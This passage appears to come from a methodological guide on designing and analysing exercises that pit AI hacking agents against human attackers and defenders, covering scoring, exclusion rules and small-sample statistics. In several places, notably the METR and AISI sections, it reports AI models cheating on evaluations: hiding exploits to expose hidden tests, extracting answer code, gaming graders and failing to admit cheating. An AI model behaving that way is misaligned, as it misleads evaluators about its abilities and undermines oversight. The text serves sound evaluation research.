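For the exercise above, the definition could read: "A breach occurs if, between the start signal and the end of hour eight, the attacker sends the organisers the 32-character code stored in the payroll record. The organisers generate a new code for each match. Control of other machines does not count." A script can check this, with little left to interpret. However, an attacker that fully controls the payroll server but never opens the record does not score a breach. Organisers who want to count such control can add a second way to score one, such as running a command with administrator rights on that server, with the server's own log as evidence. The definition should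 then cover likely borderline cases, including an attacker that can read files but not run commands, and one whose command was still running when time expired.

Judges need to score any part of the outcome that a script cannot check. They can practise on logs from old matches, compare their answers and revise the wording of the criteria until they mostly agree. The wording should then stay fixed. If it has to change during the exercise, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting the results under both the original and the revised criteria, and applying the same criteria to humans and AI.

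The judges should work separately and, as far as possible, without knowing who the attacker was. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying data, shuffling the order of the material and using graders who have no other role in the study. Hiding the attacker's identity is hard with AI agents, which type commands faster than people and write reports in a recognisable style. Someone other than the judges can rewrite the evidence as a plain timeline, and the judges can record whether they guessed the attacker's identity. When every attacker is an AI, there is no identity to hide, but the judges still don't need to know how earlier matches ended or how many breaches the claim requires.

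The estimand should also specify what the defenders know, because an AI that beats unsuspecting defenders may do worse against prepared ones. A blue team that knows it faces an AI may try to trick it, as a red-team member did to the AI defenders at the 2026 western regional final.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two judges agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that in twelve matches both judges find a breach in nine and no breach in two, and they disagree about the remaining one. Observed agreement is 11 out of 12, or 0.92. One judge found ten breaches and the other nine, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.67, and kappa is 0.75. *Principles and Guidelines* gives 0.70 as an example of a minimum for a related measure of agreement. A value above such a minimum suggests that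 the definition of a breach is clear enough, but it doesn't settle whether there were nine breaches or ten. The plan therefore needs a tie-break, such as a third judge, and the report should give the result for both counts.

### How ARTEMIS came second

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to find security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. No blue team opposed them, but the scoring raises the same issues as it would in a live exercise. The researchers had built their own agent software, ARTEMIS, and entered it in two configurations. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the work, under a supervisor drawn from several companies' models. Their headline result was that ARTEMIS placed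 second overall and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Gray Swan, a company with which four of the researchers are affiliated, described this as outperforming 90% of human participants in its announcement, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*.

The ranking came from a points total. For each valid finding *i*, Lin and colleagues added a technical complexity score, TC, to a severity weight, W:

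S = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

The severity weights were 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity combined the difficulty of detecting the flaw (DC) with the difficulty of exploiting it (EC), each on a scale from 1 to 10. An entrant received DC + EC for exploiting the flaw and DC − 0.2 × EC for only confirming that it existed.

A flaw with a detection score of 2 and an exploitation score of 8 was therefore worth 10 complexity points if the entrant exploited it and 0.4 if the entrant only confirmed it. That 9.6-point difference is larger than the 5.2-point gap between second and third place, so the distinction between exploiting and confirming a flaw needs a careful definition. Lin and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if the entrant demonstrated real impact, such as by extracting data or running code.

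The next results, except for the first row, are new calculations from the published scores. They are for the second-placed configuration, and its rank is out of the 15 entrants in the results table.

| Measure | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Total, as published | 95.2 | 2nd |
| Severity only | 54 | 2nd |
| Complexity only | 41.2 | 3rd |
| Number of valid findings | 9 | 3rd |
| Share of submissions that were valid | 82% | 10th |
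| Total with severity weights doubled | 149.2 | 3rd |
| Total with three points off per invalid submission | 89.2 | 3rd |

The configuration beat only one of the ten professionals on the share of valid submissions. The formula gave this no weight, although a client pays staff to investigate every false report. Otherwise the result holds up fairly well, since the configuration comes second or third however severity and complexity are balanced. The weights also don't look chosen to favor the AI, which did slightly better on severity than on complexity. It is safer to describe the configuration as among the best three or four entrants than as second.

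The AI's second place may be less secure than it looks in the table. The appendix lists 13 findings for a professional labelled P4, with severity weights that add up to 72, but the published results give 64. The difference equals the weight of one critical finding, and either number could be wrong. If 72 is right, P4's total rises from 85.8 to 93.8, just behind the AI, and increasing all the severity weights by a tenth would put P4 ahead.

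The scores also depend on judgements that the formula does not settle. Several entrants reported that anyone could read the university's user directory without logging in. The published ratings for this were low (2 points) for one professional and critical (8 points) for two others and the second-placed AI. The higher ratings may be justified, since most of those reports also appear to have included a login credential, but a written rule would let readers check. P4 received three critical ratings for three versions of one Dell server-management system, whereas the AI reported a group of poorly protected management systems as a single finding. Adding up points for each finding gives an advantage to entrants who split their findings. Lin and colleagues describe neither blinding nor a second scorer, and several of the AI's titles began with the word "Critical", so a scorer could probably have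 guessed where they came from.

The entrants also had different instructions. Lin and colleagues told the professionals to give a client the best value and prioritize severe flaws, but told the agents to find, exploit and log every vulnerability they could, which is closer to what earned points.

"ARTEMIS" in the headline refers to the better of two configurations, which came second. The other, which ran on GPT-5, came seventh, with 55% valid submissions, and finished ahead of half the professionals by 0.2 points. The abstract gives the cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants" as $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but that was the cost of the seventh-placed configuration. The second-placed one cost $59. According to an appendix, the researchers analysed one leading professional's approach and based a second version of the software on it. If the second-placed configuration used that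 version, a professional's work on the same network helped improve the AI's score. A plan naming one configuration before any of the professionals started would have removed the doubts about both the choice of configuration and the professional's influence.

The study also needed a rule for how many hours to score. Both configurations ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten to keep the comparison with the professionals fair. This choice is sensible and works against the AI. Still, the ten hours were not equivalent, because the agents worked continuously, with up to eight sub-agents at once, while the professionals could spread their hours over four days. The researchers also describe ten hours as a minimum in the instructions but as a maximum in the limitations. In addition, the winning professional had explored the network extensively before receiving the study's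 machine. Publishing the AI's score at both 10 and 16 hours would show whether the cut-off affected its rank.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In ICH's terms, this is a hypothetical strategy, because the scores estimate what each entrant could find if nobody intervened. Noisy scanning that would normally have got an entrant expelled therefore did not lower its score. The study handled refusals less consistently. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. Their zeros are weak evidence of their hacking ability, and neither agent appears in the ranking.

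Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests, so their statement that ARTEMIS "significantly outperforms" other agent software doesn't rest on one. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests checking a claim by rewriting it to include its population, comparison, size and scope. The ARTEMIS headline would then be roughly that one ten-hour run of the more expensive configuration, on one university's network with the defences held back, scored higher on the researchers' formula than nine of ten recruited professionals.

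### What would count as an answer

A plan also needs a decision rule, written before the first match, that states which results would support the claim, which would count against it and which would be inconclusive. In the exercise with twelve blue teams, the claim is that the AI would breach more than half of such teams. Under a simple rule, the result supports the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the breach rate lies above 50%, and counts against it if the whole interval lies below 50%.

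Assuming the twelve matches are independent, ten or more breaches would support the claim, two or fewer would count against it, and three to nine would be inconclusive. The exact interval for nine breaches runs from 43% to 95%, even though nine out of twelve looks like a clear win for the AI. For ten, it runs from 52% to 98%. If the two judges disagreed about a tenth breach, as in the earlier example, the conclusion would depend on the tie-break.

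Writing the rule down also shows whether the exercise is worth running in this form. If the true breach rate were 70%, the chance of seeing ten or more breaches would be only 25%, and at 80% it would be 56%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects. Only twelve breaches out of twelve would meet it, because eleven gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006.

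*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that hypothesis testing makes no sense for studies of how much AI improves people's abilities. It reasons that these studies do not currently feed into go/no-go decisions, so they should describe how AI changes what people do. That is reasonable for an exercise whose purpose is to learn how AI agents attack, but the published claim then has to be descriptive too, which rules out "the AI beat the blue teams". A descriptive study also needs fixed outcomes and scoring, because an analyst can choose a flattering description as easily as a flattering test.

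The same twelve matches can be far more informative about whether the AI can breach a professionally defended network of this kind at all, because one verified breach is enough to show that it can. No breaches in twelve would not settle the question, because the 95% interval for the breach rate would still reach 26%.

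## Deciding in advance which matches and runs count

The decision rule for the exercise with twelve blue teams uses the number of breaches and the number of matches. If agents crash, routers fail or defenders leave early, someone has to decide whether each affected match counts. With only twelve matches, two or three such decisions can change the breach rate by 20 percentage points.

### What goes wrong and what to do about it

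An organiser can count an affected match as a failure for the agent, count it as it stands (with whatever result the agent achieved), replay it, or exclude it. Like ICH's strategies for intercurrent events, each option answers a different question. For an AI attacker, the questions are these:

| Incident | Count as a failure | Count as it stands | Replay | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent crashes | How often does the whole configuration succeed, bugs included? | How far does it get before it stops? | How often does it succeed if someone can start it afresh? | How often does it succeed when it keeps running? |
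| Model refuses | How often does the product as sold succeed? | What does it achieve despite refusing? | How often does it succeed if the user asks again? | How often does it succeed when it cooperates? |
| Range outage | None of interest | What can it achieve in the time left? | What can it achieve on a working range? | How does it do in matches without an outage? |
| Unintended route in | Can it succeed by a route the designers meant to test? | Can it get in by any route? | Can it get in once the fault is fixed? | How does it do when it doesn't use the fault? |
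| Human help | Can it succeed alone? | What can it do with an operator? | Can it succeed alone in a fresh match? | How does it do when nobody steps in? |
| Defenders leave | Can it beat a full team? | Can it beat whoever is there? | Can it beat a full team on another day? | How does it do against teams that stay? |
| Cheating | Can it succeed within the rules? | Can it reach the goal by any means? | Can it succeed once the loophole is closed? | How does it do when it obeys the rules? |

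How to treat a crash depends on its cause. If the agent's own software fails, the match should count, because anyone else using that configuration would have the same trouble. If the organisers' server fails, a replay makes more sense, because the match provides little information about the agent. The two can look alike, since an agent may stop because the organisers gave its machine too little memory or because it started hundreds of processes at once. The plan should therefore name an engineer to diagnose each stoppage from the system logs without seeing the score.

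Human help is easier to account for if the operator logs the time of every intervention. If the claim is that the agent works alone, nothing it achieves after a hint should count, but the stage it reached before the hint can.

Matches that defenders leave early are harder to classify, because their reason for leaving may depend on how the match is going. A team that gives up because it is losing would probably have been breached, so excluding its match removes a likely success for the attacker. If a team leaves because nothing has happened for five hours, it was probably winning, and excluding the match removes a likely success for the defenders.

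In a replay after an outage, the blue team has already seen the attack, whereas an agent with no memory of earlier matches starts afresh, so a fair replay needs a reserve team. Replaying only the matches the agent lost gives it a second chance, and an agent that normally wins half its matches would then win 75%. To prevent this, the outage has to trigger the replay, whoever was ahead, and the second result has to count.

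### Every scheduled match or only those that ran as intended

An all-scheduled analysis includes every scheduled match and uses a rule fixed in advance to assign an outcome to any that did not run as planned. It is close to intention-to-treat analysis in medical research. An as-intended analysis (roughly "per-protocol" in medicine) includes only the matches that ran as planned.

Medical researchers prefer intention-to-treat analysis for trials that compare randomly assigned groups, and the same reasoning applies to exercises that compare such groups. If an organiser randomly assigns some blue teams to face an AI and others to face a human red team, the two sets of teams will be similar on average. But if the AI tends to crash in long matches against good defenders, excluding the crashed matches removes good teams from the AI's side only. The AI then looks better than the humans partly because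 the opponents left in its results are weaker.

An exercise with a single attacker has no groups to keep similar, but counting every scheduled match still prevents the analyst from dropping any and shows what a user of the agent would get. However, it mixes hacking ability with reliability. An agent that breaches ten teams and crashes in its other two matches scores 83%, which could mislead a defender whose real opponent would restart the agent after a crash. Reporting results both with and without the crashed matches is sensible, provided that the plan names one of them as the main result.

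Choosing exclusions after seeing the results is much worse than either. Suppose the true breach rate is 50%, and a quarter of matches contain a minor glitch that doesn't affect the result but would justify an exclusion. An organiser who excludes every match with a glitch still gets 50% on average. An organiser who looks for glitches only when the agent loses will exclude an eighth of all matches, all of them losses, and the measured breach rate rises to 57%. Running more matches doesn't help, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Organisers can easily do this without meaning to, since people look for an explanation when a result surprises them but not when it pleases them.

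Any check, including one for cheating, has to cover every match. A reviewer who looks for cheating only among the successes will find reasons to remove successes but none to remove failures.

Some exclusions are easy to defend even when they are decided late. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, mentions a cyber test that staff had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. Failures on an impossible test provide no information about hacking ability. The reason for exclusion is a flaw in the test, so it applies to every run by every model.

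### Twelve scheduled matches

Suppose that in the twelve matches, the AI attacker breaches six blue teams by routes the designers intended to test and a seventh through a fault in the range. Three teams contain the attack. In the remaining two matches, the agent crashes and the two permitted restarts fail.

| The two crashes | The breach through the fault | Breaches | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
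| Failures | Failure | 6 of 12 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| Failures | Excluded | 6 of 11 | 55% | 23% to 83% |
| Failures | As it stands | 7 of 12 | 58% | 28% to 85% |
| Excluded | Failure | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Excluded | Excluded | 6 of 9 | 67% | 30% to 93% |
| Excluded | As it stands | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |

Replaying the three affected matches would give somewhere between 6 and 9 breaches out of 12, depending on how the replays went.

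All six intervals contain 50%, so the claim that the AI breaches more than half of such teams remains unproven under every rule. The headline breach rate still ranges from half to 70%, depending on the rule. With slightly different results, the choice of rule would also change the conclusion. For example, nine breaches, one containment and two crashes would be inconclusive if the crashes counted as failures (9 of 12), but would support the claim if the organiser excluded them (9 of 10, with an interval from 56% to just under 100%).

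A rule like this one, written before the first match, would have fixed the answer at 6 of 12:

The main result counts every match on the published schedule. If the agent stops and two restarts fail, the match counts as "no breach" unless the attacker has already sent the code. A match also counts as "no breach" if the attacker obtained the code through a connection that the network design forbids. If the range is down for more than 30 minutes in total, the organisers replay the match against a reserve team and use the second result. An engineer who has not seen the score decides from the system logs which of these rules applies. No other incident changes the result.

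The sentence about forbidden connections is harsh because an attacker that found the fault might have got in without it. Replaying that match on a repaired network would be fairer if the organiser had a spare team. If the fault was present in all twelve matches, the engineer also needs to check whether it helped the attacker in any of the other six breaches.

This rule counts doubtful matches against the claim being tested, which is cautious when the claim is that AI can beat most blue teams. To be equally cautious, an organisation that wanted to show its network was safe from AI attackers should count doubtful matches as breaches.

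### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can matter far more than a couple of crashes. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR used software tasks with no live opponent, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

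| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, and the model's standing relative to others depends on which is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead.

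Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level. The estimate therefore rests heavily on the remaining data, and its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows, while counting them as successes credits it with a skill it may not have used.

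METR's standing rule set in advance which of the three numbers would be the main one, so readers could be sure METR hadn't chosen it for being the most striking. Even so, METR called none of them a robust measurement. A rule can stop an analyst from choosing among results after seeing them, but it can't recover the information lost to cheating. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again might recover it. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions could reduce the number of disputed attempts.

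Cyber evaluations have the same problem. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it in some runs. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). If runs are independent, those rates imply a 56% to 78% chance of at least one attempt in a set of ten runs. Many attempts fail, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. But with only ten runs per model, reclassifying one success as a failure lowers the model's success rate by ten percentage points.

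A plan also has to say how to detect cheating. Asking the agent is not enough, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another AI model to monitor the transcripts, checked this monitor against examples people had found, and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

The rules of the exercise must also state beforehand what is forbidden, because a scorer can't otherwise tell whether an agent that read about a vulnerability online was cheating or doing research the exercise allowed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes solution contamination, where a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. CAISI's examples include models that looked up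 walkthroughs for hacking challenges online and models that crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw, both of which a real attacker is free to do. In a separate test of seven models over 122 runs, AISI deliberately left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it.

### A fault that affected every run

Excluding affected runs doesn't help if a fault affects all of them, as happened on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range when it reported results in late 2026. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and AISI built it without planting a route to compromise. Its machines had automated protection, but no humans or AIs defended the network, so it was not a live exercise.

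Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI's summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, uses a different denominator for the newer models than for the older one in the same sentence. It says the newer models solved the range "in every completed run" and the older one did not solve it "in any attempt".

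Excluding the interrupted run makes little difference here, because GPT-6 Astra's result is far from the older model's zero either way. Counting the run as a failure gives 11 successes out of 12, with a 95% interval from 62% to just under 100%. Leaving it out gives 11 out of 11, with an interval from 72% to 100%.

Excluding interrupted runs could matter more if there were more of them. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, from Help Net Security, reports a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A slower model is exposed to infrastructure problems for longer, and its slowest runs are the most likely to be interrupted. If slow runs are also less likely to succeed, a success rate based only on completed runs will be too high.

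The more important problem was a misconfigured router. It let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the range, and so reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials. AISI kept the runs, disclosed the fault and described the starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold inside the network.

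This approach counts the runs as they stand, which changes what the results show. They are evidence that these models can take over such a network from a position inside it, but much weaker evidence that the models could have got in from outside. AISI's description makes this clear, but a reader who sees only "12 out of 12" will probably assume the models completed the harder task. If GPT-5.6 Sol began from the same position, the comparison between the models is still fair, because the fault would have helped all three.

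A replay was also possible in principle. Mathur gives median costs of $168 for a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for one with GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, repeating twelve runs of each would cost roughly $7,000 in model time, before staff and infrastructure. AISI says it will fix the fault in future versions and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Organisers of a live exercise could seldom repeat everything so cheaply, so they have good reason to rehearse with an attacker who is looking for faults in the range.

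Faults can also make a range harder. According to DataCentreNews UK, some runs in AISI's test with internet access had a misconfiguration that may have made the task harder. A plan that covers only unfair advantages would leave the organiser free to rerun the agent after a disappointing result.

### Which opponents belong in the ranking

When an exercise reports a rank, exclusions can also apply to the other contestants. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two capture-the-flag competitions at which the research organisation Palisade ran AI tracks in March 2025. Many of the registered teams solved nothing. The percentages below are recalculated from the published ranks, and lower is better.

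| Competition and agent | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved at least one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, best AI agent (CAI) | 20th | top 5.0% of 403 | top 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, best AI agent (CAI) | 859th | top 10.6% of 8,129 | top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's best agent | 2,496th | top 30.7% of 8,129 | top 62.5% of 3,994 |

Changing the denominator roughly doubles each percentage and moves Palisade's own agent from the top third to the bottom half. Petrov and Volkov gave both figures for the best agents in the body of the paper, but only "top-5%" and "top-10%" in the abstract. They concluded that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans in Cyber Apocalypse, but about half of the teams in that comparison had solved no challenges.

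Counting all registered teams gives the AI credit for beating people who may never have opened a challenge. Counting only the teams that solved something also removes those that tried hard and failed, so it excludes teams based on their results. It would be better to count every team that opened at least one challenge, because that happens before a team succeeds or fails. Hack The Box, which ran the platform, probably had this information, since it measures solving times from when a participant first accesses a challenge.

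The 859th place also depends on when the ranking was taken. *CAI* (2025) describes the agent framework that Balassone and colleagues later used for their matches, and gives its developers' own account of the event. After three hours, their agents had captured 30 of the 77 flags and stood 22nd. The developers then stopped the agents, and other contestants overtook them over the rest of the five-day event. The final rank therefore reflects a competition in which the agents were switched off most of the time. The rank at three hours favours the agents, because they began at full speed against people who had days to spare. The organisers could have avoided having to choose between the two ranks by fixing one scoring time and deciding beforehand how to treat a team that withdrew.

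Palisade's low rank has a similar explanation. Petrov and Volkov say that their agent software was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Scoring the agent only on the other third would measure what it could do on challenges it was built for, but not how well it did in Cyber Apocalypse overall.

### Dropouts and rehearsals

Researchers who study human defenders have to decide how to handle participants who don't finish. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), people defended a simulated six-node cloud system against an automated attacker for 40 rounds. Some also saw forecasts of how the attack might move through the system. The researchers recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, dropped three who had not finished and analysed the other 80, 40 with forecasts and 40 without. On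 average, participants with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value and those without protected 85.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

Dropping unfinished sessions can bias a comparison if people quit because they are doing badly and one version of the game makes that more likely. A simple check is to calculate how extreme the missing results would have to be to change the comparison. If all three dropouts had been in the group with forecasts, they would have needed to average about 77% to bring that group down to 85.3%. That is far below the other participants, and the gap was already too small to support a claim. Losing three people out of 83 does little harm here, but three missing matches in a set of twelve could easily decide the result.

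The same study also pooled pilot data with the main data, so each group of 40 had 10 people from a pilot and 30 from the main wave. If researchers change the task after a pilot, pooling combines people who did different tasks. If they decide whether to pool after seeing the pilot results, they can include the pilot only when it helps their result. Aref and colleagues disclosed the pooling, and both waves apparently ran within a single hour one morning, which left little time for a redesign. Reporting the main wave separately would have shown whether the pilot affected the result.

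They also acknowledged a larger weakness. Participants chose which version of the game to accept, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and no exclusion rule can correct that. They recommend random assignment and a preregistered main comparison for a follow-up.

The safest rule is never to count rehearsals, because they exist to expose problems, and organisers usually respond by changing the range, the scoring script or the agent's prompts. Organisers of live exercises will be tempted to count them anyway because matches are so scarce. Two rehearsal matches added to twelve would enlarge the sample by a sixth. Organisers who need the extra matches can state in the plan, before the first rehearsal, that a rehearsal will count only if nobody changes anything afterwards, and that they will report the result with and without rehearsals.

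## Choosing the statistical model and showing how much depends on it

After deciding which outcome to measure and which matches count, an organiser still has to choose a method for drawing a conclusion from a result such as nine breaches in twelve matches. The most common formulas assume large samples and can mislead badly at ten or twenty matches. Better methods exist for small samples, but they can give different answers, so the organiser should choose one before seeing the results.

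### Why large-sample formulas fail

The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate starts from the observed rate, p̂, and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With n matches, it is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the formula for tests of language models, whose developers often published scores with no measure of uncertainty. He assumed many questions, and his examples had between 164 and 9,622.

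With ten matches, the formula breaks down. If an attacker breaches all ten blue teams, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. If it breaches nine, the interval's upper limit is 109%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 data sets from each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With ten results, an exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77%. For an attacker whose true rate is 90%, the figure is only 65%, mainly because the attacker wins all ten matches about a third of the time, and the interval then contains only 100%.

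Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much they vary. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also performs poorly with small samples. For example, if all ten observed results are successes, every new sample will also be ten successes, so the method will show no variation.

The choice of interval formula can change a conclusion. In the exercise with twelve blue teams, nine breaches were inconclusive because the exact interval (43% to 95%) contained 50%. The large-sample interval runs from 50.5% to 99.5%, so with that formula the same result would support the claim that the AI breaches more than half of such teams. Miller also gives a general version of the standard error that divides by n − 1 instead of n. The difference is negligible with thousands of questions, but with twelve matches it moves the lower end to 49.4% and makes the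 result inconclusive again.

### Intervals for a handful of matches

The Clopper-Pearson interval, usually called the exact interval, excludes any rate that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval still uses 1.96 standard errors but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to a single point when every match ends the same way. Its coverage averages close to 95% but falls below that for some true rates.

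A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before the exercise. The analyst then uses the results to update the prior to a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior after s successes in n matches is the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval. Unlike with a confidence interval, someone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval.

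| Method | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample formula | 54% to 113% | −4% to 71% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 36% to just under 100% | 4% to 78% | 0% to 31% |
| Wilson | 44% to 97% | 10% to 70% | 0% to 28% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 42% to 96% | 10% to 71% | under 1% to 28% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. Their guaranteed coverage may be worth the extra width for a single public claim that nobody can soon check. The decision about the twelve blue teams doesn't depend on this choice, since nine breaches are inconclusive under all three methods.

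All three methods assume independent results, which fails when an agent makes several runs against the same team. Suppose it attacks each of four blue teams three times, beating three of them every time and the fourth never. It has succeeded in nine of twelve runs, but the evidence about blue teams in general is closer to three successes in four, for which the exact interval is 19% to 99%. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related results within groups. In one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, this tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction also fails with little data. They got accurate coverage from a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. But four teams provide little information about how widely the rates scatter, so the answer depends heavily on the prior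 for that spread.

For a numerical outcome such as the furthest stage reached, a permutation test does not assume a large sample. Suppose the organiser randomly assigns six blue teams to face an AI and six to face humans. The analyst calculates the difference between the two average stages, then recalculates it for each of the 924 ways of labelling six of the twelve matches "AI". The p-value is the proportion of labellings that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For yes-or-no outcomes in two groups of equal size, this is the same as Fisher's exact test. Planners should check that the exercise has enough matches for the test to reach significance. With three matches on each side there are only 20 labellings, so even the most lopsided result has a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four on each side, the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

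### Five wins against two

Suppose the AI attackers in such an exercise win five of their six matches and the human attackers win two of their six. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.24, so a report could say that the exercise found no significant difference. An equally correct calculation with uniform priors gives a posterior probability of 0.95 that the AI's true success rate is higher, so a report could also say that the AI is almost certainly better.

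The two numbers measure different things. The p-value assumes equal rates and counts uneven splits in either direction, whereas the posterior probability combines the observed results with a prior. If there is a 0.95 probability that the AI's rate is higher, there is a 0.05 probability that the humans' rate is higher. A closer comparison with Fisher's test counts only the splits that favour the AI, which halves the p-value to 0.12.

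The remaining gap between 0.12 and 0.05 comes from the caution built into Fisher's test. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 proof that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative priors. In this example, those priors start from the assumption that the humans always succeed and the AI always fails. This is equivalent to using uniform priors after deleting one AI win and one human failure, which leaves the AI with four wins in five and the humans with two in five.

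The uniform priors may be too generous to the AI. They treat the two rates as unrelated and give no weight to the possibility that the two sides are equally good. A sceptical prior does one or both of these things differently:

| Prior | Probability that the AI's rate is higher |
|---|---|
| Uniform and independent for each side | 0.95 |
| Equivalent to each side having already won 9 of 18 matches | 0.80 |
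| 50% probability of exactly equal rates, otherwise uniform | 0.66 |

With the last prior, there is still a 0.30 probability that the rates are equal and a 0.04 probability that the humans' rate is higher. Starting with a 50% probability of equal rates may be fair if "equal" includes rates too close for the difference to matter, although a critic could object that two such different attackers would never have exactly equal rates.

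Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the test results determine the interval. They warn that informative priors can be arbitrary or unjustified and bias the result. In a small exercise, however, a uniform prior also affects the result, because there are too few matches to outweigh it. An analyst who uses earlier matches to build a prior should name those matches, explain why they are comparable and also show the result under a uniform prior.

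The methods also differ in how often they produce false alarms. With six matches on each side, Fisher's test is significant only for scores of 6–0, 6–1 and 5–0. If both sides have a true win rate of one half, one of those scores occurs about 0.6% of the time, while the posterior probability favors one side at least as strongly as in this example about 15% of the time. But if the true win rates were five in six and two in six, Fisher's test would be significant in only about 15% of such exercises.

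An organisation deciding which kind of attacker to prepare for could reasonably act on the posterior probability, because reaching statistical significance would probably take years. A developer that wants to claim its AI beats human attackers should meet the stricter standard of significance. Either can be the main analysis if the plan names it and states any prior, the threshold and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. An analyst who chooses after seeing five wins against two is choosing whether to report "almost certainly better" or "no significant difference".

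The large-sample formulas are even worse here. For the same twelve matches, dividing by n gives p = 0.04 and dividing by n − 1 gives p = 0.06.

### What ten matches without a breach can rule out

An organisation may want to show that an AI attacker cannot get into its network. If the attacker fails in all ten matches, the observed breach rate is zero, but a fairly capable attacker can fail ten times through bad luck. An attacker with a true breach rate of p fails in all ten matches with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 0.26. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the breach rate is therefore about 26%.

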